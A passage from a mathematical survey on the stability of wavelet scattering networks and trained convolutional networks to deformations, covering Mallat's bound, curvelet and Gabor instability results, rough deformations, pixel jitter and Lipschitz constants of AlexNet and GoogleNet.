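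‖L_τ A_J h − A_J h‖ ≤ 2^d ‖∇φ‖₁ 2^−J ‖τ‖∞ ‖h‖ for every h,

where ‖∇φ‖₁ is the integral of the size of the window's slope. The factor 2^d allows for the strongest local distortion that the theorem permits. Applying this bound to the moduli on every path gives the term 2^−J ‖τ‖∞ in K(τ).

The other term, ‖S_J L_τ f − L_τ S_J f‖, is the commutator part. It measures how much the features of the deformed signal differ from the deformed features of the original signal. The rest of the proof deals with this term.

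### Reducing all layers to one wavelet commutator

Let W_J be the wavelet transform, which turns f into the blur f ⋆ φ_J and the responses f ⋆ ψ_λ. (W_J is an operation, unlike the energy W_n(f).) Let M take the modulus of each wavelet response. One layer of the network is then U_J = M W_J.

Because the modulus commutes with deformations, M L_τ = L_τ M. Therefore

‖U_J L_τ h − L_τ U_J h‖ = ‖M W_J L_τ h − M L_τ W_J h‖ ≤ ‖W_J L_τ h − L_τ W_J h‖,

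where the inequality holds because M is nonexpansive. The nonlinear step contributes no error of its own, and we need only bound the commutator of the linear wavelet transform.

Mallat gives an example of a nonlinear step that would fail here. It replaces the modulus by multiplying a wavelet response by e^{−iηx}, where η is the centre of its band, and then adjusting the overall phase so that a shift has no effect. Like the modulus, this moves the response to low frequencies, but averaging the result gives the Fourier magnitude at η. The step does not commute with stretching. Applying it before a stretch by s and applying it after give results that differ by a phase that includes sηx. Far enough from the origin, this phase reaches half a turn and the two results are opposite numbers, so the commutator has norm 2 however small the stretch is.

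To extend the bound to all layers, let B be the norm of the wavelet commutator, the smallest number for which ‖[W_J, L_τ]h‖ ≤ B‖h‖ for every h. Feed L_τ f into the network. Exchanging the deformation and the first layer causes an error of at most B‖f‖. Later layers process this error, but they are nonexpansive and cannot enlarge it. The second layer now acts on the deformed moduli L_τ U_1 f, and exchanging the deformation with this layer adds at most B‖U_1 f‖. Continuing to the end gives

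‖S_J L_τ f − L_τ S_J f‖ ≤ B (‖U_0 f‖ + ‖U_1 f‖ + ‖U_2 f‖ + …).

The errors from the layers only add up, because no layer enlarges the difference between two inputs. If each layer could double a difference, an error from the first layer could become eight times as large after three more layers.

### Adding up infinitely many scales

It remains to show that B is small when the deformation is small. The squared commutator of the wavelet transform is a sum over its channels:

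‖[W_J, L_τ]f‖² = ‖[A_J, L_τ]f‖² + Σ_λ ‖f-error in channel λ‖²,

where the error in channel λ is (L_τ f) ⋆ ψ_λ − L_τ(f ⋆ ψ_λ). Each of these errors is at most a constant times ‖∇τ‖∞ ‖f‖, and the same constant works at every scale. But the theory allows signals with arbitrarily fine detail, so there are infinitely many fine scales. Adding the same bound infinitely many times gives infinity.

For a uniform stretch, we can avoid this by treating each frequency separately. The stretch causes an error of about s |ω ψ̂_λ′(ω)| in channel λ at frequency ω, which is negligible unless ω lies in or near the channel's band. With one Gaussian channel per octave, each as wide as a quarter of its centre frequency, the squared errors at any frequency add up to at most about 11 s². The commutator for these wavelets is therefore at most about 3.3 s ‖f‖, however many scales there are.

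A general deformation stretches different places by different amounts. The commutator then mixes frequencies, so we can no longer treat each one separately. Mallat divides the scales into three ranges.

At the coarsest scales, the wavelets are much wider than the differences in displacement, ‖Δτ‖∞, so these differences have little effect. The effect shrinks geometrically as the wavelets get wider. The local change in area adds an error proportional to ‖∇τ‖∞. This error does not shrink as the wavelets get wider, but its sum over all scales stays finite because wavelets at different scales occupy nearly separate frequency bands.

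The middle range contains about log(‖Δτ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞) scales. Mallat adds a bound of C‖∇τ‖∞ for each, which produces the logarithm in K(τ).

The finest scales cause the main difficulty. Mallat approximates the deformation near each point by the uniform stretch that matches it there. A wavelet of width 2^−j covers only a small neighbourhood, in which the stretch varies by at most about 2^−j ‖Hτ‖∞. The errors from this approximation halve at each finer scale, so their sum is finite and produces the term ‖Hτ‖∞. The local stretches themselves leave an error of size ‖∇τ‖∞ at every scale, which does not shrink as the scales get finer.

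A standard way to bound such an operator is to look at its kernel k(y, z), the weight with which the signal at z enters the result at y, and integrate the absolute value of k. Here that fails, because the sum over scales makes the kernel grow too fast as z approaches y. Mallat instead uses Cotlar's lemma, which applies to sums of operators that barely interact. Let Q_j be an operator whose norm is the square of the remaining error at scale j. Mallat shows that

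‖Q_l Q_j‖ ≤ C² 2^{−|j−l|} (‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞)⁴.

A wavelet has zero average, so a narrow wavelet gives almost no response to something that varies only on a much larger scale. Applying one operator after another therefore gives almost nothing when their scales are far apart. Cotlar's lemma then bounds the norm of the whole sum by a geometric series, whose total is at most a constant times (‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞)². Taking the square root completes the bound on B.

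A network for digital images needs less than this, because the pixel spacing sets a finest scale. With J scales, adding the squared errors of the wavelet channels bounds their combined error by a constant times √J ‖∇τ‖∞, with no second derivatives. At J = 5, √J is about 2.2. Cotlar's lemma is needed to keep the bound finite no matter how finely the image is sampled.

### The change cannot be smaller than linear

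By the theorem, halving a deformation halves the bound. A uniform stretch shows that no bound could shrink faster, for example in proportion to ‖∇τ‖∞². Stretching an image by s spreads the same brightness over a larger area and raises its norm to (1 − s)^{−d/2} ‖f‖. The full network conserves energy, so the norm of the features rises by the same factor. The features must therefore move by at least the difference between the two norms:

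‖S_J L_τ f − S_J f‖ ≥ ((1 − s)^{−d/2} − 1) ‖f‖ ≥ (s/2) ‖f‖.

For a two percent stretch of an image, this lower bound is about 0.02 ‖f‖. The argument uses only the growth in total energy, so dimming the stretched image to restore its norm would remove the bound. Even then, the features would still change roughly in proportion to the stretch. A one percent stretch changes a wavelet's response to a wave on the flank of its band by about 3 percent of the peak, and half that stretch changes it by about half as much. Mallat's lower bound does not show whether the factor m, the logarithm or the second derivatives are necessary.

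### A two percent enlargement

Consider a round picture 256 pixels across, enlarged by two percent about its centre, with an averaging window of 2^J = 32 pixels. A point on the edge is 128 pixels from the centre and moves by 2.56 pixels. The first term of K(τ) is therefore 2.56/32 = 0.08. Opposite edges move apart by 5.12 pixels, so ‖Δτ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞ = 5.12/0.02 = 256. The natural logarithm of 256 is about 5.5, which makes the second term 0.02 × 5.5 ≈ 0.11. The second derivatives are zero inside the picture. (Outside it, where the image is black, the displacement has to level off, which adds a little to these figures.) Altogether K(τ) ≈ 0.19, and for a network of order two

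‖S_J L_τ f − S_J f‖ ≤ 3 × 0.19 × C ‖f‖ ≈ 0.57 C ‖f‖.

A wider window reduces the first term of K(τ) but blurs the positions of features. The table shows this trade-off for the same enlargement. Its last two columns list the shares of energy that Bruna and Mallat measured on photographs.

| Window 2^J (pixels) | 2^−J ‖τ‖∞ | K(τ) | Positions kept per channel | Energy at order 2 | Energy at order 3 |
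|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1,024 | 1.54% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 256 | 4.05% | 0.16% |
| 32 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 64 | 8.9% | 0.61% |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 16 | 14.4% | 1.54% |
| 128 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 4 | 21.98% | 3.56% |

With a window of 8 pixels, most of K(τ) comes from displacement. When the window is 128 pixels, the displacement term is no larger than ‖∇τ‖∞, and Bruna and Mallat treat it as negligible at that width and above. But each channel then keeps only four positions, so the features record little about where anything is in the picture. With the widest window, a network of order two also loses the 3.56 percent of the energy at order three, and adding a third order to recover it raises m from 3 to 4.

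As the averaging window's scale 2^J grows, the features become exactly invariant to shifts in the limit. For a shift by c, Mallat bounds the change in the features by a constant times 2^−J |c| multiplied by the combined norm of all the unaveraged moduli. This norm can grow with J because a wider window adds paths, but for signals without too much high-frequency energy, it grows no faster than about √J. Since 2^−J halves each time J increases by one, the bound goes to zero. An approximation argument extends this limit to every signal of finite energy.

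With a finite window, one can predict much of a displacement's effect. If a feature map has slope ∇S_J[p]f(x), moving it by τ(x) changes it by about −τ(x) · ∇S_J[p]f(x). Mallat proves that subtracting this predicted change replaces the term 2^−J ‖τ‖∞ in K(τ) with 2^−2J ‖τ‖∞². In the example, the term falls from 0.08 to 0.0064. One can also use the same approximation to estimate how far each point has moved, for instance between two video frames, since each path gives one linear equation for the unknown displacement τ(x).

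### The missing constant

The bound of 0.57 C ‖f‖ is useful only if C is below about 3.5. The features of the original have norm at most ‖f‖ and those of the enlarged picture at most about 1.02 ‖f‖, so even without the theorem their distance cannot exceed about 2 ‖f‖. Mallat proves that C exists but does not give its value, and in the proof C stands for a constant that changes from one line to the next. The theorem therefore establishes how fast the change in the features shrinks with the deformation, but it does not give a number for certifying a particular network.

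K(τ) also depends on the unit of length. With lengths in pixels, the logarithm in the example is 5.5. With lengths in picture widths, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1, so the logarithm is replaced by the minimum value of 1 and K(τ) drops to about 0.10, apart from the effect of levelling off outside the picture. The theorem holds in both units with the same C because scattering treats all scales alike. However, second derivatives are 256 times as large in the larger unit, so a deformation with fine ripples would have a much larger K(τ).

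The averaging part of the bound can be calculated explicitly. The Gaussian window that Bruna and Mallat use has a standard deviation of 0.7 times 2^J, which gives ‖∇φ‖₁ ≈ 1.8. For a two percent enlargement, the allowance for local distortion is about 1.04 instead of 2^d = 4. The averaging part is then at most about 0.15 times the combined norm of the moduli of orders 0 to 2. That norm is at most √3 ‖f‖, so this part of the bound is at most about 0.26 ‖f‖.

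The commutator part is harder to pin down for general deformations. Chung (2026), in *Random Dyadic Shift Scattering*, obtains an explicit constant for a related network that processes one-dimensional signals. Instead of convolving with wavelets, this network analyses the signal on a grid of intervals that halve in length from one scale to the next, and it averages the results over random positions of the grid. With the Haar wavelet, a step up followed by a step down, and J + 1 scales, Chung bounds the commutator of the first-order channel before the final blur by

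10.4 (J + 1) ‖τ′‖∞ ‖f‖.

With six scales and a two percent deformation, the proved bound is about 1.25 ‖f‖, not far below the trivial limit of about 2 ‖f‖. Chung also estimated the worst case numerically for one smooth deformation, using a closely related error that leaves out the modulus. As the number of scales grew, this error levelled off at 2.0 to 2.2 times ‖τ′‖∞ ‖f‖, or about 0.04 ‖f‖ at two percent. That is roughly thirty times smaller than the proved bound for six scales, but the numerical estimate is not a guarantee.

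## Which filters, deformations and signals does the guarantee require?

A guarantee against small deformations can come from the signals or from the filters. A smooth signal hardly changes when its points move a little, so the output of any nonexpansive map hardly changes either. Nicola and Trapasso call this stability "inherited" because the features get it from the signals. It requires smooth signals, but almost nothing of the network beyond being nonexpansive. They call Mallat's guarantee "structural" because its proof depends on how a deformation interacts with the wavelets' frequency bands. Structural stability also covers rough signals, but it requires particular filters and fairly smooth deformations.

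### Smooth signals and any nonexpansive network

Let f be an image whose gradient ∇f has finite norm. On the straight path from x to x − τ(x), the brightness changes by

f(x − τ(x)) − f(x) = −∫₀¹ τ(x) · ∇f(x − tτ(x)) dt.

No path is longer than ‖τ‖∞. If ‖∇τ‖∞ is at most 1/2, deforming an image can at most double its norm, and the same goes for its gradient along the path, so

‖L_τ f − f‖ ≤ 2 ‖τ‖∞ ‖∇f‖.

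Koller and colleagues proved an estimate of this form in 2018. A nonexpansive Φ cannot increase the distance between the two images. If we measure frequency in cycles per unit of length, the norm of the gradient is at most 2π‖f‖_H¹, where ‖f‖_H¹ is the Sobolev norm for s = 1. Getter and Trapasso, in *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering*, therefore write the bound as

‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ 4π ‖τ‖∞ ‖f‖_H¹.

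This kind of argument does not require particular filters. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, applied it to a very broad class of networks. Each layer may have its own filters, which can be wavelets, Gabor filters or unstructured filters, and its own Lipschitz nonlinear function. It may also keep only every R-th sample of its output. One condition on each layer's filters, nonlinear function and sampling factor is enough. For signals with no frequencies above some limit, they obtained stability to deformations in which no entry of ∇τ exceeds 1/(2d) for d-dimensional signals, or 1/4 for images.

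They concluded that stability is "guaranteed by the network structure per se" and that this helps to explain the success of deep convolutional networks. The second claim is hard to accept on this evidence. The identity map, which returns the pixels unchanged, is also nonexpansive and satisfies the same inequality, so the bound cannot explain why a network's features are better than raw pixels.

If the stripes in the earlier image are replaced by a smooth wave with the same period of ten pixels, stretching the image by one percent moves points 500 pixels from the border by five pixels. The wave's gradient has norm (2π/10)‖f‖ ≈ 0.63‖f‖, so the inherited bound is 2 × 5 × 0.63‖f‖ ≈ 6.3‖f‖. Two images of this norm can never be further apart than about 2‖f‖, so the bound is uninformative. It becomes informative only for displacements well below the period, such as a tenth of a pixel, where it is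 0.13‖f‖. Mallat's K(τ) does not depend on the period, and it gives less weight to a shift of the whole image, which the inherited bound counts in full.

Inherited stability also holds with much less smoothness, but at a slower rate. For a signal of regularity H^s with s between 0 and 1, Getter and Trapasso show that the change is at most a constant times ‖τ‖∞^s ‖f‖_H^s. This is because waves much longer than the displacement hardly change, and a signal with some regularity has little energy in the shorter waves, which may change completely. The rate is the best possible for the pixels themselves. For example, shifting the white bar by c changes it by √(2c), and the bar has regularity H^s for every s below 1/2. Even a logarithmic penalty on high frequencies gives a bound that tends to zero with the displacement, although reducing the displacement from a thousandth to a millionth may only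 halve the bound.

Another advantage of Wiatowski and Bölcskei's approach is that it does not require the wavelet to meet the admissibility condition. In 2015 they knew of no published wavelet in two or more dimensions that met it. The lack of a known example matters little for a scattering network of two or three layers, because the commutator argument does not use admissibility, but it does matter for statements about paths of unlimited length.

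### Narrow channels and small rotations

Curvelets and shearlets might seem natural replacements for the wavelets in Mallat's proof. Both are families of elongated ripples that represent curved edges with few coefficients. They do this by using more orientations at higher frequencies, so each filter responds to a narrower range of directions. In 2022 Nicola and Trapasso left the stability of scattering networks built from such filters as a question for future work, and in July 2026 Getter and Trapasso answered it for images.

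Two exponents, α and β, describe the filters, with 0 ≤ β ≤ α ≤ 1. A channel at frequency 2^j covers a patch of the frequency plane about 2^(αj) long in the radial direction and about 2^(βj) wide across it. Covering every direction at that frequency takes a number of orientations proportional to 2^((1−β)j). Wavelets have α = β = 1, so they need the same number of orientations at every scale. Gabor filters have α = β = 0, curvelets and shearlets have α = 1 and β = 1/2, and wave atoms, which are designed for oscillating textures, have α = β = 1/2.

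Consider a patch of fine stripes with frequency 2^j, and tilt it by a small angle of ε radians. Its frequency moves sideways by about ε2^j. It leaves a channel of width 2^βj when

ε ≈ 2^βj / 2^j = 2^−(1−β)j.

For β = 1/2 and j = 10, the frequency is 1,024 and the channel is 32 wide. A deformation of about 3 percent (32/1,024) is enough, equivalent to a tilt of less than two degrees. At j = 20, the frequency is about a million and the width is 1,024, so 0.1 percent is enough. These figures leave out a constant factor that depends on the filters, so they are only orders of magnitude.

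| Filters | β | Deformation that crosses a channel, j = 10 | j = 20 | Regularity needed for stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | H¹ |
| Curvelets, shearlets, wave atoms | 1/2 | 3% | 0.1% | H^1/2 |
| Wavelets | 1 | about 100% | about 100% | finite energy (at fixed depth) |

Wavelet channels widen in proportion to frequency, so the deformation needed to move a pattern out of its channel does not shrink as frequency grows. With eight orientations, each channel covers about 22 degrees at every scale, and only a rotation of about that size moves a pattern out of it. Adding orientations narrows the channels by the same factor at all frequencies, so the required deformation gets smaller but does not approach zero as frequency grows.

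Getter and Trapasso turn this arithmetic into a theorem. For every β below 1 there are signals f_j of norm 1, smooth deformations τ_j and a constant c > 0 such that, for all large j,

‖S₁L_τ_j f_j − S₁f_j‖ ≥ c,

where S₁ stands for the first-order scattering coefficients. Meanwhile τ_j and all its derivatives, up to any chosen order, shrink in proportion to 2^−(1−β)j. Making the deformation smoother is therefore no help.

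The proof begins with a wave packet, a localized ripple whose frequencies all lie in a small disc inside one channel. The disc's width does not change as j grows. A small rotation moves the disc far enough that it no longer overlaps any channel it overlapped before. The packet is built so that the chosen filter turns it into a ripple with a fixed envelope, and averaging the modulus of that ripple gives a fixed positive value. After the rotation, the same filter gives exactly zero. The features therefore differ by at least that fixed value divided by the packet's norm.

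A rotation of the whole plane moves distant points a long way, so in the proof Getter and Trapasso rotate only the inside of a large disc and let the displacement fade smoothly to zero outside it. This hardly affects the result because the packets have almost all their energy inside the disc. The step requires the filter's response to stay away from zero and vary slowly near the packet's frequency. Getter and Trapasso construct a smooth Parseval filter bank that meets both conditions for every pair of exponents.

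The instability is present even without the modulus, because the commutator of the linear filter bank with the deformation also stays above a positive constant. Adding layers does not remove it, because deeper networks still output the first-order coefficients along with all the others. Requiring the sum in Mallat's bound, ‖U_0 f‖ + ‖U_1 f‖ + …, to be finite does not remove it either, because for the packets in the proof this sum stays below a fixed limit as j grows.

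The instability arises at ever higher frequencies, but a digital image has a maximum frequency. An image 2,048 pixels across can represent up to 1,024 cycles per picture width, which corresponds to j = 10. Reaching j = 20 would require about two million pixels in each direction. On ordinary photographs, a curvelet scattering network is therefore vulnerable to tilts of a degree or two, but not to tilts too small to see. Gabor filters are vulnerable to much smaller tilts. The theorem rules out a bound that holds at all resolutions, but it does not measure how often real images come near the worst case.

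### How much regularity restores stability

The same ratio of frequency to channel width determines which signals the guarantee covers. As before, swapping the order of a stretch by s and a filter causes an error of about s|ωψ̂′(ω)|. The frequency response of a channel of width 2^(βj) has a slope of about 2^(−βj), so at frequency 2^j the error is about s·2^((1−β)j). This is s when β = 1, but for smaller β it grows with frequency, in proportion to the weight that the Sobolev norm H^(1−β) gives that frequency.

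Getter and Trapasso prove the corresponding bound for the full network. If β is below 1 and ‖∇τ‖∞ stays below some fixed number less than 1, then

‖S L_τ f − S f‖ ≤ C (‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞) ‖f‖_H^(1−β).

The filters' frequency responses must be smooth on the scale of the channel's width, up to fourth derivatives. Under this assumption and those of the instability theorem, H^(1−β) is the exact regularity threshold for signals. The packets have ‖f_j‖_H^s of about 2^sj and deformations of about 2^−(1−β)j. When s is below 1 − β, any bound proportional to the product of these two quantities would therefore tend to zero, while the features stay a distance c apart.

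This bound has no factor m for the number of layers, unlike Mallat's bound for fixed depth. Shifting a filter's response towards zero frequency leaves its modulus unchanged and lowers its Sobolev norm. Each layer therefore multiplies the H^(1−β) norm of the remaining signal by at most a fixed factor below 1, and the errors of all layers form a geometric series with a finite sum. As β approaches 1, that factor approaches 1 and the sum grows without limit, so Mallat's theorem for wavelets is not a limiting case of this one and needs a separate proof. The low-pass filter is also fixed here, so the bound lacks the factor 2^−J.

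With β = 1/2 and a signal in H^1/2, making the deformation 100 times smaller lowers the structural stability bound by a factor of 100 and the inherited bound by a factor of 10. With Gabor filters, the structural bound requires a signal in H¹, and for such signals the inherited bound is already proportional to the deformation. The geometry of Gabor filters therefore doesn't reduce the smoothness required for a proportional bound, although these filters have the fastest guaranteed energy decay from layer to layer.

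Like the white bar, an image with a sharp edge narrowly fails the condition for curvelets, even though curvelets were designed for edges. A camera blurs every edge slightly, which makes the norm finite. If the blur removes frequencies above R, the edge's contribution to the squared H^1/2 norm grows like log R, and its contribution to the squared H¹ norm grows like R. Raising R from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the edge's contribution to the curvelet bound by about 1.4 and to the Gabor bound by 10.

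The names of the filter families refer here to channel shapes, so a particular set of curvelets or shearlets has the guarantee only if it also satisfies the smoothness conditions and keeps its orientations as separate channels. According to Getter and Trapasso, Mallat's was the only earlier structural theorem for a full-depth network under deformations of space, because results for graphs and manifolds (curved surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives) concern finite-width constructions or other kinds of change, such as changes to the domain itself.

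### Rough deformations

Mallat's theorem requires a displacement with two derivatives. Nicola and Trapasso looked for the least smoothness that suffices, using the Hölder classes C^γ. For γ between 0 and 1, τ belongs to C^γ if |τ(x) − τ(y)| is at most a constant times |x − y|^γ. For γ between 1 and 2, τ must have a derivative that satisfies the same condition with exponent γ − 1. For example, a displacement equal to |x|^(3/2) near zero belongs to C^(3/2), but its second derivative is infinite at zero, so Mallat's bound does not apply to it.

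Mallat's bound still holds for γ between 1 and 2 if ‖Hτ‖∞ is replaced by the Hölder constant of ∇τ, the largest value of |∇τ(x) − ∇τ(y)| / |x − y|^(γ−1). In Mallat's proof, the error from treating the deformation as locally uniform halves with each finer scale. With γ = 3/2, the error is multiplied by about 0.71 at each finer scale, so the sum over scales is still finite. At γ = 1 the error need not shrink at all, so summing over scales no longer guarantees a finite bound.

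Below γ = 1 there are counterexamples in one dimension, for wavelets that respond only to a bounded range of positive frequencies. Nicola and Trapasso take a single smooth signal f and a smooth displacement τ with slopes up to 1/2, and squeeze both by 2^n:

f_n(x) = 2^(n/2) f(2^n x), τ_n(x) = 2^−n τ(2^n x).

A strong local distortion τ can push part of a signal's energy into a distant frequency band, where it follows other paths through the network. Squeezing the signal and the distortion together by a factor of 2^n moves this effect to a finer scale without weakening it. The squeezed distortion τ_n has the same slopes as τ, but its largest displacement shrinks by a factor of 2^n and its C^1/2 size falls like 2^(−n/2). At n = 20, the displacement is about a millionth of what it was and the C^1/2 size about a thousandth. The features still change by at least a fixed amount, which is the same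 for every n and every averaging scale J.

Each τ_n is infinitely differentiable, so roughness does not cause this instability. The example shows that neither small displacements nor smallness in any class below C¹ is enough for stability. The slopes must also be small, as they are in Mallat's bound.

The borderline case, where τ has bounded slopes and no further smoothness, remained open in this paper. Nicola and Trapasso come close for one-dimensional signals with no frequencies above R. For every ε > 0, they bound the part of the change due to ‖∇τ‖∞ by

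C (1 + 2^J R)^ε ‖∇τ‖∞ ‖f‖,

where C depends on ε. The product 2^J R measures how many of the signal's fastest oscillations fit into the averaging window. If it is 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the extra factor is about 2. The same estimate would follow in higher dimensions from a logarithmic bound on the energy inside the network, which they expect to hold but do not prove.

The theorem for narrow channels allows displacements with only bounded slopes because it requires signals with H^(1−β) regularity, which controls the error. This regularity is not available for wavelets and signals of finite energy.

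### Pixel jitter

Some displacements have no slope to speak of. If the position of every pixel is slightly wrong, and the errors at neighbouring pixels are unrelated, τ jumps from point to point. Nicola and Trapasso (2021), in *On the Stability of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, allow any bounded displacement, continuous or not. They assume that the signal has a finest scale s, in the sense that it is a sum of copies of one smooth bump of width s placed at regular intervals of s. Splines and signals with a highest frequency both have this form. For any Lipschitz map Φ with Lipschitz constant Lip(Φ), the change in the features is at most

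- C Lip(Φ) (‖τ‖∞/s) ‖f‖ if the displacement is at most s, and
- C Lip(Φ) (‖τ‖∞/s)^(d/2) ‖f‖ if it is larger.

The bound depends on displacement and signal scale only through their ratio. A half-pixel displacement gives a ratio of 0.1 for an image whose finest details are five pixels wide, and 0.5 if they are one pixel wide. For images, d = 2, so the exponent d/2 in the second rate is 1 and the bound is proportional to the ratio throughout. For sounds, d = 1, so the two rates differ and the second grows as the square root of the ratio.

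No choice of filters removes this dependence. For example, suppose a pattern alternates between 1 and −1 on stripes of width s, and a deformation leaves the points with value 1 unchanged while every other point takes its value from a distance s away. All points now have the value 1. The pattern's energy has moved from a high frequency to zero frequency, so the output of a network that conserves energy must change. For displacements much larger than s, the energy can also grow. If τ(x) = x for all |x| below K, every point in that range takes its value from x = 0, and a bump of width s centered there spreads into a plateau of width 2K. In one dimension, a displacement a hundred times s can thus raise the signal's norm about tenfold.

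Nicola and Trapasso show that both rates are sharp for wavelet scattering networks, so against irregular displacements a scattering network guarantees no better rate than any other map with the same Lipschitz constant. The bound depends on the signal's scale s, not on the averaging window 2^J. It also applies to trained networks, but only to the extent that their Lipschitz constant can be controlled.

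Real jitter is random and may be unbounded, as with Gaussian errors. For random displacements whose size has the same distribution at every point, the expected squared change in an image's features is at most a constant times Lip(Φ)² E[|τ|²] times the square of a norm that measures the image's smoothness. A few large displacements therefore have little effect on average if the mean squared displacement is small. The norm must be strong enough that a finite value guarantees a continuous image, because on a discontinuous image, a displacement that sends a whole region to a single point would have no well-defined result.

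### Many scales at once

The logarithm in Mallat's bound can grow as a network covers more scales. The explicit bound for the one-dimensional network with random grids is proportional to the number of scales, and Chung asks whether such growth is avoidable there.

A single grid really can accumulate errors. Under a uniform stretch by ε, each scale of the grid produces an error pattern that repeats from cell to cell. The patterns at different scales largely fail to cancel, and Chung proves that for large J the total error is at least

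c σ_ε √(J + 1) − C ε.

The number σ_ε depends on the wavelet and the stretch. Chung computed it for two standard smooth wavelets, db4 and sym4, and found it positive at stretches of 5, 10 and 20 percent, but there is no general proof that it is positive. It is also small, at 0.0065 for sym4 and a 10 percent stretch, so σ_ε √(J + 1) would reach the size of the stretch only at about 240 scales. This growth with J is therefore more an obstacle to a uniform theorem than a practical problem.

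Averaging over all positions of the grid removes it. The mean squared error then becomes a sum over frequencies, each with its own weight, and only a few scales contribute noticeably to any one frequency. Averaging also turns the displacement at each point into a mere change of grid position, so only the local distortion is left and no logarithm appears. For wavelets with a Hölder continuous derivative of exponent δ, and displacements with two continuous derivatives, Chung obtains

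‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖ ≤ C (a + a b^δ + a^δ b + 2^−J ‖φ′‖₁ ‖τ‖∞) ‖f‖,

where a = ‖τ′‖∞, b = ‖τ″‖∞ and the unit of length is the coarsest interval. The constant C does not depend on the number of scales. For db4, δ is about 0.6. If a and b are both 0.02, the two mixed terms add about 0.004 to the 0.02 from a alone. The result extends to a network with a separate channel for each scale and a second layer, which is closer to Mallat's design.

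The error depends on the smoothness of the wavelet. The Haar wavelet has jumps, and on a single grid the error at one scale can be as large as a multiple of √ε because a small stretch carries part of the signal across a jump. When the grid position is random, the expected number of jumps near any given point is proportional to ε, and the error falls to order ε. For Haar, Chung proves a bound that does not depend on the number of scales, but only for uniform stretches and with an extra logarithm of 1/ε. The bound remains a conjecture for general deformations, though Chung's numerical estimates support it.

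For smooth wavelets, part of the constant in the uniform bound comes from a general theorem on singular integrals that gives no numerical value. The choice is therefore between an explicit constant that grows with the number of scales and a constant of unknown size that does not depend on the number of scales.

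## Why do trained convolutional networks come without a comparable guarantee?

A trained convolutional network does have a finite Lipschitz constant. Each layer applies filters with finite weights and then, in most designs, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and never increases distances. A finite number of these steps can stretch a distance only by a finite factor. The designer of a scattering network fixes that factor at 1, but nothing in ordinary training keeps it small.

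Even with a small Lipschitz constant, a network is stable to deformations only if its filters nearly commute with them, as wavelets do. A filter that holds N cycles of a wave has a bandwidth of roughly 1/N of its centre frequency, so stretching a matching wave by a fraction 1/N moves it out of the band. All wavelets in a family have the same N, but N is unconstrained in a trained network. A filter eleven pixels wide, the size in AlexNet's first layer, can hold about five cycles of a wave with a period of two pixels, which is harmless under small stretches. Ten layers of three-pixel filters can together act like one filter 21 pixels wide, with ten cycles, and more layers can narrow the band further. Bietti and Mairal (2017) point out in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* that a single high-frequency cosine filter on a large patch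 in the first layer is enough to make a network unstable, particularly for signals with isolated high frequencies.

### Multiplying the layers

Balan, Singh and Zou (2017), in *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended the layer-by-layer proof for scattering to filters that amplify. Let B_m be the Bessel bound of layer m, the largest factor by which its filters can multiply a signal's energy. With D_m again standing for the squared distance that enters the layer after m moduli, and A_m for the part that leaves as output, the one-layer inequality becomes

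A_m + D_{m+1} ≤ B_{m+1} D_m.

If every B_m is 1, this is the inequality for scattering. If B_m is 4, the layer can double a distance, and the next layer starts from the doubled distance. Combining the inequalities for a network with M + 1 layers gives

‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖² ≤ B_1 · max(1, B_2) · … · max(1, B_{M+1}) ‖f − h‖².

The maximum with 1 is there because a later layer that shrinks distances cannot shrink the outputs that have already left the network.

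Most trained networks also add channels together inside a layer. At each frequency, such a layer multiplies the vector of the channels' Fourier coefficients by a matrix whose entries are the filters' frequency responses. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The largest spectral norm over all frequencies is the Lipschitz constant of the layer's linear part, and its square is the Bessel bound. If a network passes only its last layer to the classifier, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

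The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate the network's constant even when each layer's constant is exact. Suppose one layer multiplies fine detail by 10 and leaves coarse shading alone, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the two layers multiply everything by 10. The product is exact only when the signals that the first layer amplifies most are also the ones that the second layer amplifies most.

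For networks with outputs at several layers, a Lipschitz bound can also be loose because it ignores that energy leaving as output at one layer cannot pass to the next. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) accounts for this with a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly. In a toy four-layer network, this lowers the bound on the Lipschitz constant from 2.03 to 1.69. It makes no difference for networks with outputs only at the end.

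### Three figures for AlexNet

Zou and colleagues computed the product of the layer constants for two trained networks, AlexNet and the 2014 network GoogleNet, up to the last convolutional layer. AlexNet's five constants are 0.26, 6.78, 6.54, 13.39 and 16.09, and their product is about 2,510. GoogleNet has 21 factors, none above 7.7, with a geometric mean of about 4.2, so their product is more than ten trillion. In a scattering network every factor is 1, so the product is also 1.

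They also measured how much the networks really stretch distances. The table gives the results.

| Quantity | AlexNet | GoogleNet |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | 2.51 × 10³ | 9.67 × 10¹² |
| Largest stretch among a million pairs of photographs | 0.0073 | 0.048 |
| Largest stretch among random pairs, without the ReLUs | 0.091 | 1,100 |
| Largest local constant at 500 photographs | 1.44 | – |

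The stretch for a pair of photographs is the distance between their features divided by the distance between their pixels. Two unrelated photographs differ in thousands of directions at once, and the features respond weakly to most of them. The stretch therefore describes typical differences between photographs, and some small, carefully chosen change could still produce a much larger stretch.

The local constant measures that effect at one photograph. Near a given image, each ReLU either passes its input or outputs zero, and each max-pooling step selects the largest of several neighbouring values. With these choices fixed, the network is a linear map. Zou and colleagues deleted the inactive rows and columns from the layers' matrices, multiplied the reduced matrices and computed the spectral norm of the product, which is the exact slope of the features in the most sensitive direction. The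 largest value was 1.44, about 200 times the largest stretch between two photographs.

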